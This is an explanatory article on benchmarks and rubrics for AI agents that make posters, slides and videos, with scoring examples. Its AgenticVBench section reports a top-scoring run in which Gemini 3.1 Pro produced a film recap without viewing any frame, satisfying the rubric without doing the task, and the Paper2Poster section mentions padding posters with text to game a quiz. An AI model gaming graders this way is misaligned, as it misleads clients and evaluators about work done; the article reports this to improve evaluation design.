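Sol's slides separate the experimental results of single models on validation data from the test results of several models combined, and label each number with its conditions. DeepSeek's slides put results from different experiments under the heading "Evidence at equal budget", with a shared note about equal depth, parameters and computation. A viewer has to go back to an earlier slide to find out which results the note applies to. The judge gave Sol +2 for local organization and DeepSeek −1.

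This is a hard case because all the requested results are there. A general audience might never notice the problem, but researchers need to know which comparisons are fair. The criterion has a weight of only 5, so it accounts for a small part of the 9.55-point difference between the decks.

Another task asks for five cards that teach the public about hurricane forecast cones, the maps of where a storm's centre may go. People will read the cards on their phones. Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both had a base of 50, but their quality adjustments were 21.65 and −5.55:

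- GPT-6.1 Sol: 50 + 21.65 = 71.65
- Claude Sonnet 5: 50 − 5.55 = 44.45

The fourth card explains the symbols on the map. Sol gives each class of symbol its own band with a prominent definition, while Sonnet scatters smaller explanations over a crowded set of panels. On a phone view 390 pixels wide, Sonnet's essential text repeatedly shrinks to about 5 to 8 pixels, and the judge rated its typography −2. Sol's supporting labels are also too small, so the judge rated its typography −1.

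A script can measure text size, so Ouyang and colleagues could have made a minimum size a requirement. That would have changed the deduction for small text. In a task with ten acceptance groups, failing one takes off five points. Typography has a weight of 7, so even a rating of −3 takes only 3.5 points off the total. But under a fixed minimum, a tiny copyright line would fail just as a tiny storm warning would, while a judge can tell which one the reader needs.

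### Results for nine agents

Ouyang and colleagues ran nine combinations of model and harness on all 211 tasks, with a limit of 7,500 seconds per task. The agents didn't see the rubrics.

| Model | Base (maximum 50) | Quality adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.51 | 21.01 | 70.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.40 | 19.98 | 69.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.44 | 16.59 | 65.03 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48.72 | 13.67 | 62.38 |
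| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.61 | 12.42 | 60.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.07 | 5.87 | 51.95 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.21 | 5.49 | 50.70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.02 | 2.25 | 47.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.96 | 0.16 | 42.12 |

The best and worst totals are 28.40 points apart. Quality accounts for 20.85 of those points (73.4%), and requirements account for the rest. Even the weakest agent passed about 84% of its acceptance groups on average. On requirements alone, the top five agents would have scored within two points of each other, but their quality adjustments range from 12.42 to 21.01.

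The overall ranking doesn't hold for every kind of work. Opus 5.5, third overall, scores 69.53 on static graphics but only 57.05 on web interfaces, where Kimi K3.1 Pro (59.95) and DeepSeek (59.79) score higher. The museum might get better results by using one agent for its poster and another for its booking page.

Agents nearly always produced something people could open and use, but the text was often hard to read. Across eight of the agents, direct usability got a negative rating in only 2.43% of assessments, while typography and legibility got one in 52.31%. Traceability, craftsmanship and support for claims were each rated negatively in about a quarter.

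All these figures depend on one judge, GPT-6 Astra, which is also the top-scoring model. It judged its own work, though in a separate session. Ouyang and colleagues leave validation by people and independent judges to future work. Until that validation is done, Astra's 1.15-point lead over Sol deserves little trust. The larger gaps are more believable, particularly where readers can check the fault themselves, as with the text on the hurricane cards.

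### The weights are choices

Ouyang and colleagues chose to give Visuals half of the quality score. A museum that cared mostly about accurate explanations might prefer to give Content half. The choice of weights can change which of two posters wins. Suppose one poster gets +2 on every Visuals criterion and 0 on everything else, while another gets +2 on every Content and Organization criterion and 0 on the rest. Under the official weights, the first poster gets 12.5 points and the second gets 10. If the four dimensions had equal weights, the first would get 6.25 and the second 12.5.

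Ouyang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by changing one rule at a time while keeping the same deliverables and the same judgments. For four of the agents, the totals moved by this many points:

| Model | Equal steps between ratings | Equal weights for the four dimensions | Credit for each item passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +7.31 | +0.42 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +6.04 | +1.01 | +0.58 |
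| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.52 | +2.22 | +2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.36 | +1.15 | +3.14 |

If the rating steps are equal, each is worth 16.67 points, so ratings of +1 and +2 earn more than under the official rules. This raises Astra's score by 7.31 points but hardly affects agents with ordinary ratings. Weighting the dimensions equally raises Gemini's score by 2.22 points, because it does better on Organization and Delivery than on Content and Visuals. Giving credit for individual items raises Sonnet's score by 3.14 points, because it often passed only part of a group. The eight agents with results under all three changes stayed in the same order each time.

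More extreme weights would change little either. Basing the quality adjustment on Delivery alone would make Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon swap places, and basing it on any one of the other three dimensions would leave the average ranking of all nine agents unchanged. Perhaps strong agents are better on every dimension. It's also possible that the judge's general impression of a deliverable influences every rating, and the published scores can't rule that out.

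The share of the gap between Astra and Sonnet that comes from quality depends somewhat more on the scoring rules. It is 79% with equal steps between ratings, about 73% with equal weights, and 82% with credit for individual items. Quality still matters more than requirements in all three cases, but the exact figure of 73.4% depends partly on the scoring.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has different priorities. Its rubric contains 129 pass-or-fail criteria, deliberately weighted so that within a category one "ultra important" mistake outweighs up to five important ones, on the grounds that the first makes a workbook much less usable while the others only make it less good. The accuracy of the final calculation can count for 10.36% of the score, and the correct file extension for only 0.08%. That seems right for spreadsheets, but there is no comparable basis for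 deciding whether a poster's layout should count for 8% or 15%.

### DuMateBench: a model drafts the rubric and people review it

Writing separate criteria for hundreds of tasks is slow, so some benchmark designers have a language model write the first version. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 tasks from real user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. The outputs include text documents, slides, spreadsheets, images and code.

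For each task, a model first proposes checks that a script can run, and people review them. There are 1,257 checks, about six per task, and 93% test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains the required content. A model then drafts a rubric from the instructions, the checks and the list of reference materials. Reviewers examine whether its criteria are clear, cover the task and can be assessed. All of this happens before anyone scores an agent's output, and the same rubric applies to every agent.

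A rubric has three to 16 weighted criteria, and a model judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4 using anchored levels. If the deliverable doesn't provide enough evidence to judge a criterion, it scores zero. The final score gives 30% weight to the share of checks passed and 70% to the judge's score. For example, an agent that passes five of six checks and averages 3 out of 4 from the judge gets 0.3 × 0.833 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.775.

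Unlike VisualArtifactSpec, DuMateBench gives partial credit for each check. It also separates requirements from quality less cleanly. "Requirement completeness" makes up 34% of the criteria in the judge's rubrics, compared with 12% for readability. A missing section can therefore lower the score twice, once through the script and again through the judge.

Niu and colleagues tested five agents with four models each, and all 20 combinations scored higher on the checks than with the judge. The best was DuMate with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.909 on the checks, 0.832 with the judge and 0.855 overall. DuMate, their own agent, came first with every model. But the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not one of the tested models, so no model graded its own work.

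The 30/70 split between checks and the judge's score decided one close result. With GPT-5.5, the agent Claude Code passed more checks than OpenClaw (0.861 against 0.828), but OpenClaw scored higher with the judge (0.759 against 0.749). Claude Code finished ahead overall, 0.783 to 0.780. OpenClaw would have finished ahead if the checks had counted for less than about 22% of the total score.

### Can fixed criteria recognise a good surprise?

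Using the same criteria for all agents makes their scores comparable. It also prevents evaluators from deciding that a quality such as bold colour matters only after seeing it in a poster by an agent they favour. The criteria also help developers, because knowing that half of an agent's deliverables have legibility problems is more useful than knowing that its average score is 60.

But a rubric can contain its author's assumptions about how to do the job. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists unnecessarily requiring a particular tool, method, structure or format as a common defect. If the task is to read a data file with a Python program, the rubric should accept any software library that reads the file correctly, unless the user specified one. For the museum, "includes a photograph of a wreck" would be a bad criterion if the brief didn't ask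 for a photograph, because a drawing might work better.

Removing bad criteria doesn't help with good qualities that nobody thought to list. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that creative work can be valuable in ways the evaluator never anticipated, and that scoring the parts separately can't replace judging the whole. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, goes too far in arguing that there is nothing to anchor a rubric when a task has many valid outputs. There are countless good posters for the shipwreck exhibition, but people have to be able to read the dates on all of them. The argument about judging the whole is harder to answer. A designer might set one small line of type at the bottom of a huge dark page, like a wreck on the sea floor, and a judge who rates legibility, layout and mood separately could miss why it works.

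Rating anchors partly address this objection because they describe how good the result should be without prescribing a particular design. VisualArtifactSpec reserves +3 for designs that go beyond the conventional solution and also solve a problem in the task. *CreBench* (2025), by contrast, rates originality separately, on a five-point scale from a generic idea to a conceptually surprising one, so a surprising poster could get full marks for originality even if it sent visitors to the wrong entrance.

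Suppose an agent designs the museum's poster so that children can fold it into a paper boat and take it home. If the brief says that the exhibition is for families, a judge might rate the poster's contextual aesthetics +3 instead of 0, which would add 3.5 points. However, none of the 18 criteria covers whether people will keep the poster or play with it. The anchors allow for unexpected ways of doing well on a listed criterion, but they don't add new criteria. A rating of +3 also requires evidence of substantial benefits, and the judge can use only the brief, the files and the inspection records, which don't show children using the poster.

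Another approach is to refine the rubric using actual attempts before finalising it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare several attempts at a task, write criteria based on where they differ, and revise any criteria that miss errors or penalise valid alternatives. On a spreadsheet benchmark, these rubrics still passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written from the task description alone. The refined rubrics didn't fail any output that the benchmark's own checker accepted, but posters have no such checker to identify wrong outputs.

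*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to build training tasks. An agent attempts each task, and for each criterion the attempt doesn't fully meet, a model judges whether the agent, the task or the rubric is at fault. The system repairs faulty tasks and criteria and repeats the process. If the same criterion still isn't fully met after three rounds, for reasons other than the agent's ability, the system discards the task. Both methods depend on the attempts they start from, so if no agent tries a folding poster, for example, neither will reveal that the rubric doesn't allow for one.

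A judge could instead write new criteria for every output, as in *CriticGen* (2026), a system for evaluating written answers. Such a judge could give the paper boat credit for being foldable and check whether the dates are still visible after folding. But it would rate a conventional poster by different criteria, so the museum couldn't tell whether a boat that scored 4 was better than a conventional poster that scored 3.

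## Documents, slides and static designs

An evaluator can examine a slide, report or poster as a rendered image or as a native file, which contains its text boxes, table cells and chart data.

Suppose the maritime museum receives its poster as one flat picture. The poster looks good and prints well, but if the museum changes the closing date, nobody can select the old date and retype it. A tidy PowerPoint file is easy to correct, but its text may still run off the printed page.

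| What the evaluator wants to know | Rendered image | Native file |
|---|---|---|
| Does any text overflow or overlap? | Visible | Easy to miss, because it depends on fonts and line breaks |
| Is the text legible? | Visible at the real viewing size | Gives size and colour, but not always what lies behind the text |
| Can the client correct a date? | Hidden | Visible |
| Does the chart still contain its data? | Hidden | Visible |
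| Do the slides have animations? | Hidden in a still image | Visible |

Neither view shows whether the date is right. For that, the evaluator needs the source material.

### Checking a deck against its source

Some early benchmarks scored slides by how closely they matched a reference. The method in *AutoPresent* (2025) pairs the text boxes, images and shapes on an agent's slide with those on a reference slide, then compares their content and position. *PPTAgent* introduced PPTEval, in which a model judge rates a deck's content, design and coherence. The judge uses the same general questions for every deck, so it may not detect that a deck lacks a figure the client asked for.

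Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PresentBench*, wrote a separate checklist for each of 238 tasks. Each task comes with source material, such as a conference paper, a textbook or a company's financial report, averaging 34 pages. The instructions set a number of slides (16 to 20, for example), list the required sections and the points to make in each, and forbid any information that the source doesn't support. The checklists contain 54.1 yes-or-no questions on average, plus one for every slide in the deck:

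- **Fundamentals** (13.0 questions): whether the slides follow logically and their titles match their contents
- **Visual design and layout** (17.0): whether the design is consistent, legible and uncluttered
- **Completeness** (12.6): whether the required sections and points are there
- **Correctness** (11.5): whether the required content agrees with the source
- **Fidelity** (one per slide): whether everything on the slide has support in the source

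Suppose the museum wants a deck for its trustees, based on the exhibition's fact sheet. If the deck gives the closing date as 29 July instead of 29 August, it passes the completeness question about dates but fails the correctness question, and the slide fails on fidelity. If the deck leaves out the closing date, it fails both questions, because a missing item counts as incorrect. An invented forecast of 40,000 visitors fails only on fidelity, because nobody asked for a forecast.

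The model judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, answers each question in a separate call and cites the slides that support its answer. The total is the average of the five groups' scores. NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, came first of eight systems with 62.5, the average of 81.0, 62.8, 67.8, 56.0 and 45.1. Manus 1.6 got 57.8 and Qwen came last with 35.9. Because the groups count equally, a question in a smaller group affects the total more. At the average group sizes, a wrong fact lowers the total by about 1.7 points under correctness, and a layout fault lowers it by 1.2.

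NotebookLM's fidelity score of 45.1 means that the judge found something unsupported on more than half of the slides in an average deck. The test is strict, since a slide with one unsupported detail fails just as a slide with five invented numbers does. *SlideLab* (2026) separates these cases by counting the unsupported claims on each slide. The pass-or-fail rule may also favour sparse slides, which have fewer statements to get wrong. Gamma had the best fidelity score, 54.1, but scored only 22.6 for visual design.

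Chen and colleagues also had people rank decks from five of the systems on 24 tasks. The checklist rankings had an average correlation of 0.532 with the human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. PPTEval's rankings averaged 0.303. Leaving out the fidelity questions raised the checklist's correlation to 0.673. People typically took about three minutes to rank five decks, which is too little time to compare them with 34 pages of source material. Chen and colleagues therefore think the human rankings reflect what people can see quickly, such as structure and layout. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by giving people longer. It would be a poor reason to stop checking facts, because the people who use a deck still need its facts to be right.

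### Calculating how good slides look

Visual quality doesn't always need a judge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlidesGen-Bench*, calculate it from the slide images. They gave nine slide-making systems up to 189 source documents and measured four features of the results:

- **Usability**: the contrast between text and its background
- **Harmony**: how well the colours fit established combinations, and how consistent they are across the deck
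- **Engagement**: how colourful the slides are, and how much this varies
- **Rhythm**: how cluttered the slides are, and how much the clutter changes from one slide to the next

The contrast calculation starts from luminance, a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

ratio = (lighter luminance + 0.05) ÷ (darker luminance + 0.05)

contrast score = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(21)

Black text on white has a ratio of 21, the maximum, and scores 1. If the museum prints its dates in a pale grey with a luminance of 0.5 on white paper, the ratio is 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, and the score is 0.21. The formula ignores text size, so tiny black type like the text on the hurricane cards can still score 1.

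The formula for changes in clutter comes from medicine, where doctors use it to measure variation in heartbeats. It squares each change between neighbouring slides, averages the squares and takes the square root. If three slides have clutter scores of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.38, the changes are 0.06 and 0.08, and the result is about 0.07. Yang and colleagues consider results of 0.01 to 0.1 healthy, lower ones monotonous and those above 0.30 jarring.

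Rhythm has a large effect on the total score for looks. Skywork's image-generating mode came first with 27.28 and Quark came last with 16.86, and rhythm accounts for 72% of the gap. Rhythm was also the best single predictor of human rankings, with a correlation of 0.618, against 0.574 for contrast and 0.224 for colourfulness. All four measures together reached 0.71. A model judge rating the same aspects reached 0.57, and agreement between people was 0.85.

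Yang and colleagues had tuned some of the formulas' settings to match people's rankings of 50 pairs of slides, so some of this agreement comes from the tuning. The formulas have the advantage of giving the same deck the same score every time, but they don't account for meaning. In a deck about shipwrecks, photographs of cruise ships could score as well as photographs of wrecks.

### Six levels of editability

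The same benchmark sorts decks by how well someone could edit them:

- **Level 0**: The slide is a flat image, so its text is only pixels.
- **Level 1**: People can edit the text, but it may be in fragments, with a separate box for each line.
- **Level 2**: Text and graphics are proper objects that stay sharp when enlarged, but the deck has no overall structure.
- **Level 3**: Related objects form groups, and a change to the master slide (the deck's shared template) carries through to every slide.
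- **Level 4**: Charts contain their own data.
- **Level 5**: The deck also has working animations, video or sound.

The Level 4 test catches a fault that is invisible in a picture. A bar chart may be just a group of rectangles drawn at the right heights. It looks correct, but right-clicking it in PowerPoint brings up "Ungroup" instead of "Edit Data", so someone has to resize the rectangles by hand when the data changes.

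A deck has to pass every level in order. One with excellent animations and fake charts stops at Level 3. None of the nine systems reached Level 4, and the best-looking decks were among the hardest to edit:

| System | Score for looks | Editability |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, image mode | 27.28 | Level 1 |
| Kimi, image mode | 26.58 | Level 1 |
| NotebookLM | 22.82 | Level 0 |
| Zhipu | 22.06 | Level 2 |
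| Gamma | 17.09 | Level 2 |
| Quark | 16.86 | Level 3 |

NotebookLM, the winner on PresentBench, is at the bottom here. The results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues convert PowerPoint files to PDF before the judge sees them, so editability can't affect their scores. That may be fine for a talk given once, but a company that updates the same deck every month would do better to look at both results.

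The levels are a rough guide to what a client needs. Yang and colleagues put every PDF at Level 0, but a PDF may be what the museum's printer asked for. A client who only wants to correct a date doesn't need animations. Yang and colleagues also limit web-based decks to Level 2, because an evaluator can't inspect the master slide or the chart data through a browser.

An image model can still edit a flat image by redrawing it with the change. *InfoVis* (2026) includes a benchmark with 584 tasks for editing images this way and 943 for creating new slide images. An evaluator has to check the rest of the image as well as the requested edit, because a model that corrects the museum's closing date might also alter a ticket price while redrawing the poster.

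### Editing a deck that already exists

People often revise existing slides instead of starting from nothing. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this work, unrelated to the similarly named PPTEval. It has 120 tasks, ten for each of 12 openly licensed PowerPoint decks. For example, an easy task is to centre the title on slide 4, a medium one is to sort a table alphabetically, and a hard one is to replace a diagram with a simpler flowchart.

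A model explored the decks and suggested 471 tasks, and six people chose and refined the final set from these. Models also drafted the rubrics, but people still spent about 150 hours correcting them.

The rubrics use both a deck's file and images of its slides. The scoring software compares the original file with the edited one to find changes to slides that the agent should have left alone. It also reads animations and transitions from the file's code, since they don't appear in a screenshot. Where many answers are acceptable, a language model judges the wording or a vision model looks at images of the slides.

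Each rubric is a tree of checks, some of them critical to the task and others not. The score for a group of checks is:

score = critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average), with a minimum of 0

One task is to add a purple box labelled "Proc 3" next to the existing boxes on slide 8. Suppose the critical checks are the label, the colour and the position, and the agent gets only the position wrong, so its critical average is 0.67. If it leaves the other slides alone but doesn't match the style of the existing boxes, its non-critical average might be 0.5. Its score is then 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.52. Under the stricter rule that Gandhi and colleagues started from, one failed critical check would have reduced the score to zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing.

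Gandhi and colleagues tested this scoring on 30 tasks, for which people deliberately made useless, partly right and perfect attempts. The rubrics correctly identified all the useless attempts and 89% of the perfect ones, but put only 44% of the attempts with "some progress" and 62% of those with "significant progress" in the right range. A score of 0 or 1 is therefore more trustworthy than a score of 0.4. Before testing the agents, they fixed the problems they had found, so the final rubrics should be somewhat better.

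Claude Opus 4.5, using the screen, mouse and keyboard, got a perfect score on 45% of the tasks and averaged 0.57. The same model did better when it edited the files through code, with 62% perfect scores and an average of 0.81. Five people with varying PowerPoint skills got 80% and 0.90. Editing through code did not work for some features, including design themes and SmartArt diagrams, that at least one agent using the screen could handle.

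Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to the best agents now. They also call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, suggested the tasks, helped to draft the rubrics and made the judgments they required. It came second among the agents using the screen, with 42%.

### A quiz that a reader takes from the poster

A research poster has to convey a long paper's main points to someone who may stop for only a few minutes. *Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a quiz. It uses 100 papers from AI conferences, each with its authors' poster. The papers average about 12,000 words and the posters 774.

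For each paper, OpenAI's o3 model writes 100 multiple-choice questions, half about details stated in the text and half about broader understanding. Six vision models, standing in for readers from casual to expert, then answer the questions after being shown only the poster.

An agent could cheat by covering the poster in text from the paper. To discourage this, Pang and colleagues adjust the quiz score for length:

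adjusted score = quiz score × (1 + 1 ÷ max(1, L ÷ W))

L is the length of the poster's text and W is the median length for the human-made posters. If W is 800 words, an 800-word poster that scores 70 out of 100 has an adjusted score of 70 × 2 = 140. A 1,600-word poster that scores 80 has an adjusted score of 80 × 1.5 = 120, so the shorter poster ranks higher. Posters below the median length get no further bonus.

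Posters that GPT-4o drew as images in 2025 were attractive at first glance, but their text was often garbled and they scored poorly on the quiz. Pang and colleagues also report that quiz scores correlate closely with human evaluations.

A passed quiz shows, at best, that the answers are on the poster in a form that a vision model can read. It may not show even that, because the model may have guessed or may remember the paper from its training. One way to check would be to give the quiz without the poster. If a model gets 45 questions right without it and 75 with it, the poster accounts for only 30 of the correct answers. *Any2Poster* (2026) instead tells the model to answer "NA" if the poster lacks the information and otherwise to name the part of the poster that supports its answer.

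A poster can pass the quiz without gaming it and still communicate poorly, because a model can read text in a crowded corner that a person would skip. A poster can also get full marks if it is ugly or contains false statements that none of the questions cover.

A design can also fail a question without being faulty. If the museum's marketing manager leaves the tour times off the poster to make room for the wreck, the poster will fail a question about tour times. Yang and colleagues, who give slide decks a similar ten-question quiz, found that missing content caused 57.7% of the wrong answers and wrong values caused 21.9%. Another 6.6% were the evaluation's fault, because the vision model failed to extract the information from the slide.

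The choice of questions can change which system scores best. NotebookLM had the highest correctness score on PresentBench but averaged 74.2% on Yang and colleagues' quiz, second from last, while Zhipu came first with 88.3%. The source documents differ, and the products may have changed between the tests. Another possible reason is that each system gets instructions on which points to include in PresentBench, while the quiz covers whatever a model picked out of the source document. A system that follows instructions well could do better on PresentBench than one that keeps as many details as possible.

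### Posters and infographics made as pictures

Image models can produce a whole poster in one step, with no text boxes for a script to read. Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *BizGenEval*, test 26 image-generation systems on slides, charts, web pages, posters and scientific figures. They examine four abilities for each:

- writing the requested text correctly
- putting things in the right places
- giving each object the right properties, such as blue for the adult ticket and green for the child's
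- using knowledge or reasoning that the request calls for

There are 400 requests and 8,000 yes-or-no questions, all verified by people. With 20 questions per image, a system can have a high average score even if many of its images are unusable. If its images had a 95% chance of passing each question, and mistakes were independent, only about 36% of them would pass all 20. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in the harder images, so the share would be higher. The museum could still use a poster with a slightly misplaced logo, but it would have to throw away one with the wrong price, especially since it couldn't edit the picture.

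Any number in an infographic can also be wrong. An image model may draw a bar too tall or leave out a category, and the result can look as polished as a correct chart. IGenBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests infographics for factual errors. Graphic-Design-Bench, also from 2026, is another benchmark of static designs.

### Agents that look at their own work

Evaluators find many of these faults by looking at the finished pages, and agents can do the same before submitting their work. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 inspected images of its work in only 15% of GDPval runs, although many of its failures were obvious formatting errors.

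Under one prompt, the agent had to convert every page or slide to an image, look at each one and zoom in where necessary. It had to look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, and then run a script to find blank pages and objects outside the page. It had to fix any problem it found and then start the checks again.

With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work in 97% of runs. The rate of egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work to the professionals' five percentage points more often.

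The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, because the prompt also included much other advice, such as using fonts that every computer has. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the improvement only partly to inspection. Before the change, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and afterwards none did. Inspection may have had little to do with that, since the prompt also banned a special hyphen that some computers display badly. The researchers also gave the agent more internet access and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, which could have contributed to the better results with graders.

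GPT-5 looked at its work in nearly every run, yet the rate of egregious errors in PowerPoint files was still 64%. It must often have failed to detect a fault in the image or failed to fix one it had detected. Newer models may do better at both, but a record that an agent inspected its slides still isn't evidence that they are sound.

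## Videos and animations

An evaluator can judge a slide from a single image, but some faults in a video appear only when it plays. Suppose the maritime museum also wants a 30-second film to promote its shipwreck exhibition. The ticket price might disappear before viewers can read it (pacing), a ship might have two masts in one shot and three in the next (continuity), or the narrator might mention the north entrance while the film shows the south one (synchronization). The film might also contain a stray black frame, which is easy to miss because at 25 frames per second it lasts only 0.04 seconds.

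Some automatic measures can't detect faults like these. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that a common measure of how well a video matches its description ignores order and motion, because it scores each frame separately and averages the results. The museum's film would therefore get the same score if it were played backwards.

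### Three ways to make a video

An agent can edit footage that someone has supplied, write code that draws an animation, or have a video model generate footage from a description. Wang and colleagues distinguish systems by what the agent actually revises, which may be the clip itself, a timeline or a program. This also determines what an evaluator can check without watching:

| Method | What the evaluator can open | Easy to check | Still needs viewing |
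|---|---|---|---|
| Editing supplied footage | The original footage and a timeline of clips and cuts | Order of shots, cut points, length | Whether the story makes sense |
| Animating by code | The program that draws each object | Wording, positions, speeds and times | Whether objects cover each other and viewers can follow |
| Generating footage | Usually only the finished clip | Length, picture size, presence of sound | Nearly everything else, including the text on a sign |

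An agent can fix a wrong closing date in a coded animation by changing one line of code, but in generated footage it may have to remake the whole shot.

*Seedance 1.0* (2025), which presents a video model, evaluates generated footage using criteria drawn up with film directors. The criteria cover whether movement is plausible, stable and lively, whether the clip follows the instructions, and how good it looks. For clips generated from a photograph, they also cover whether the people, materials and lighting still match the photograph. The paper argues that ordinary viewers often favor attractive pictures and overlook finer differences.

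A benchmark score for "video" may cover only one of these methods. Ouyang and colleagues class only two of the 32 animation and video tasks in VisualArtifactSpec as editing supplied media.

### AgenticVBench: 100 post-production tasks

Post-production is the work that turns raw footage into a finished film. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 post-production tasks, developed with 20 professionals who each drafted tasks from their daily work at film studios, AI film studios, video AI companies or in independent production. The team kept four kinds of task that came up in all these settings and that a script or a list of yes-or-no questions could score. It left out tasks that would have required judging appearance without a reference.

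| Family | Tasks | The agent's job | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Choose a clip for each slot in a storyboard and join them | Script |
| Repair | 18 | Find and fix a defect in a video | Script |
| Sequencing | 28 | Put 7 to 20 shuffled clips in order | Script |
| Repurpose | 36 | Turn a long video into a short trailer, recap, teaser or social media clip | Script for format; people for picture, story and sound |

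**Assembly** offers three candidate clips for each slot. One comes from the original film, and the other two are AI-made variants that differ from it in one respect, such as the camera angle. The score corrects for guessing:

score = (share of slots correct − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

An agent that fills three of four slots correctly gets (0.75 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.63. One that guesses gets 0 on average.

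In **Repair**, the agent has to find and fix a defect in a video, such as background noise, blur, a repeated stretch or two shots in the wrong order. The client's request doesn't give the defect's exact time. For sound and picture faults, the script compares the agent's video with the broken one, which counts as 0, and a good version, which counts as 1. Repairing the damaged stretch makes up 90% of the score, and leaving the rest alone the other 10%. An agent that repairs the damage 60% of the way and changes nothing else gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

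The **sequencing** score is the product of three fractions: how close the clips are to their correct positions, the share of clips in the right relative order, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are correct. This makes the score strict. If an agent swaps only the fourth and fifth of eight clips, the fractions are 0.94, 0.88 and 0.57, and the score is 0.47.

**Repurpose** most resembles an ordinary commission. The source lasts between four minutes and three hours, and the brief describes the audience, platform, tone and required length. Each rubric has about 30 yes-or-no items. A script checks the format, and people judge qualities such as whether the edit includes the important turns of the story and whether the sound is in time with the picture. The professionals rewrote or removed any item that depended on a preference between two plausible edits, so the benchmark is better at identifying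 competent trailers than inspired ones.

### How the agents compared with human editors

Cao and colleagues ran seven models in 20 combinations of model and harness, three times per task. The best combination scored 31% overall. GPT-5.5 came first in every task family. It scored 0.38 on Assembly, compared with 0.81 for human editors, and 0.30 on Repurpose, compared with 0.95. The Assembly scores are corrected for guessing, and they imply that GPT-5.5 chose the right clip about 59% of the time and the editors about 87%.

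These editors came from university film programmes, mostly undergraduate and graduate courses. A separate group of 20 professionals helped write the tasks. Three editors did each task in a representative sample, and Cao and colleagues used the middle of their three scores. Experienced professionals might have done even better.

The limit of 30 minutes per task probably held the agents back, since the tasks take people between half an hour and a week. On Repurpose, Cao and colleagues attribute 83% of the failures to agents losing track of long material. These agents typically spent their budget transcribing the source or looking through frames and never reached the edit. The results don't show how newer models released since would do with more time.

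On Repair, agents struggled mainly to locate the defect. They often produced a playable video but fixed the wrong part, typically missing the defect by 15 to more than 100 seconds. When the researchers revealed the location, scores rose by 13 percentage points but stayed far below the editors'. The agents also had trouble with the repair itself, especially when it required colour grading or sound restoration.

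A fault in a video may not be visible in any single frame. In one case, someone had swapped two stretches of a Formula 1 broadcast. Claude Opus 4.7 looked over 240 small frames, one per second, and found nothing unusual. It then transcribed the commentary and read the on-screen leaderboard, where the lap count and the drivers' positions jumped back and forth. It used this information to find the cut points and put the stretches back in order.

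The highest-scoring Repurpose run is more troubling because the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never looked at a frame of the film it was summarizing. It had to make a 60-second recap of *KNEAD*, a comedy about a housewife and an alien. It wrote the narration from the brief, took four clips from fixed times, and added music made of three steady tones. The brief evidently contained enough of the plot for a plausible recap. Rubrics for this kind of job need some items that an agent can satisfy only by watching the film, such as the picture showing the event the narrator is describing.

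### Lessons and talks

An evaluation of an educational video should measure whether people learn from it. *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) tested agents that write code for Manim, a program for mathematical animations. The topics and reference videos came from 117 lessons by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown.

Their TeachQuiz has a model answer ten multiple-choice questions about a topic, first without the video and then with it. Since the model already knows most of the mathematics, they instruct it to treat that knowledge as blocked. With videos by the Claude Opus 4.1 version of their agent, the share of correct answers rose from 5% to 91%. An unrelated video raised it by only 4 points, so the gain depends on the video's content. A model instructed to ignore what it knows about calculus is still a poor substitute for a pupil, because it may easily follow a muddled explanation.

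Chen and colleagues therefore also showed videos to 40 people, most of them middle-school pupils. Viewers of the agent's two-minute lessons answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and viewers of the professional lessons answered 78.8% correctly. But the professional lessons lasted 17 minutes on average, and 36% of viewers finished them, compared with 64% for the agent's. The quiz scores reflect how well the lessons held pupils' attention more than how well they explained the subject.

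The scores from the model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed most from the viewers' scores on layout, where the model gave the agent's videos 90.6 out of 100 and people gave them 60.2. Chen and colleagues explain that people notice when one object covers another even briefly, while video models often miss it. The gap may also exist because Gemini 2.5 Pro had served as the critic that identified layout faults for the agent to fix, so any fault it missed was likely to go unrepaired and then unpenalized.

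*Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) applies a similar quiz to conference talks. It pairs 101 research papers with the talks their authors recorded. Its agent turns a paper into slides, narration in the author's voice, a video of the author speaking and a cursor that points to the relevant part of the slide. A video model answered 84.2% of detailed questions correctly after watching the agent's talks and 73.8% after watching the authors' own.

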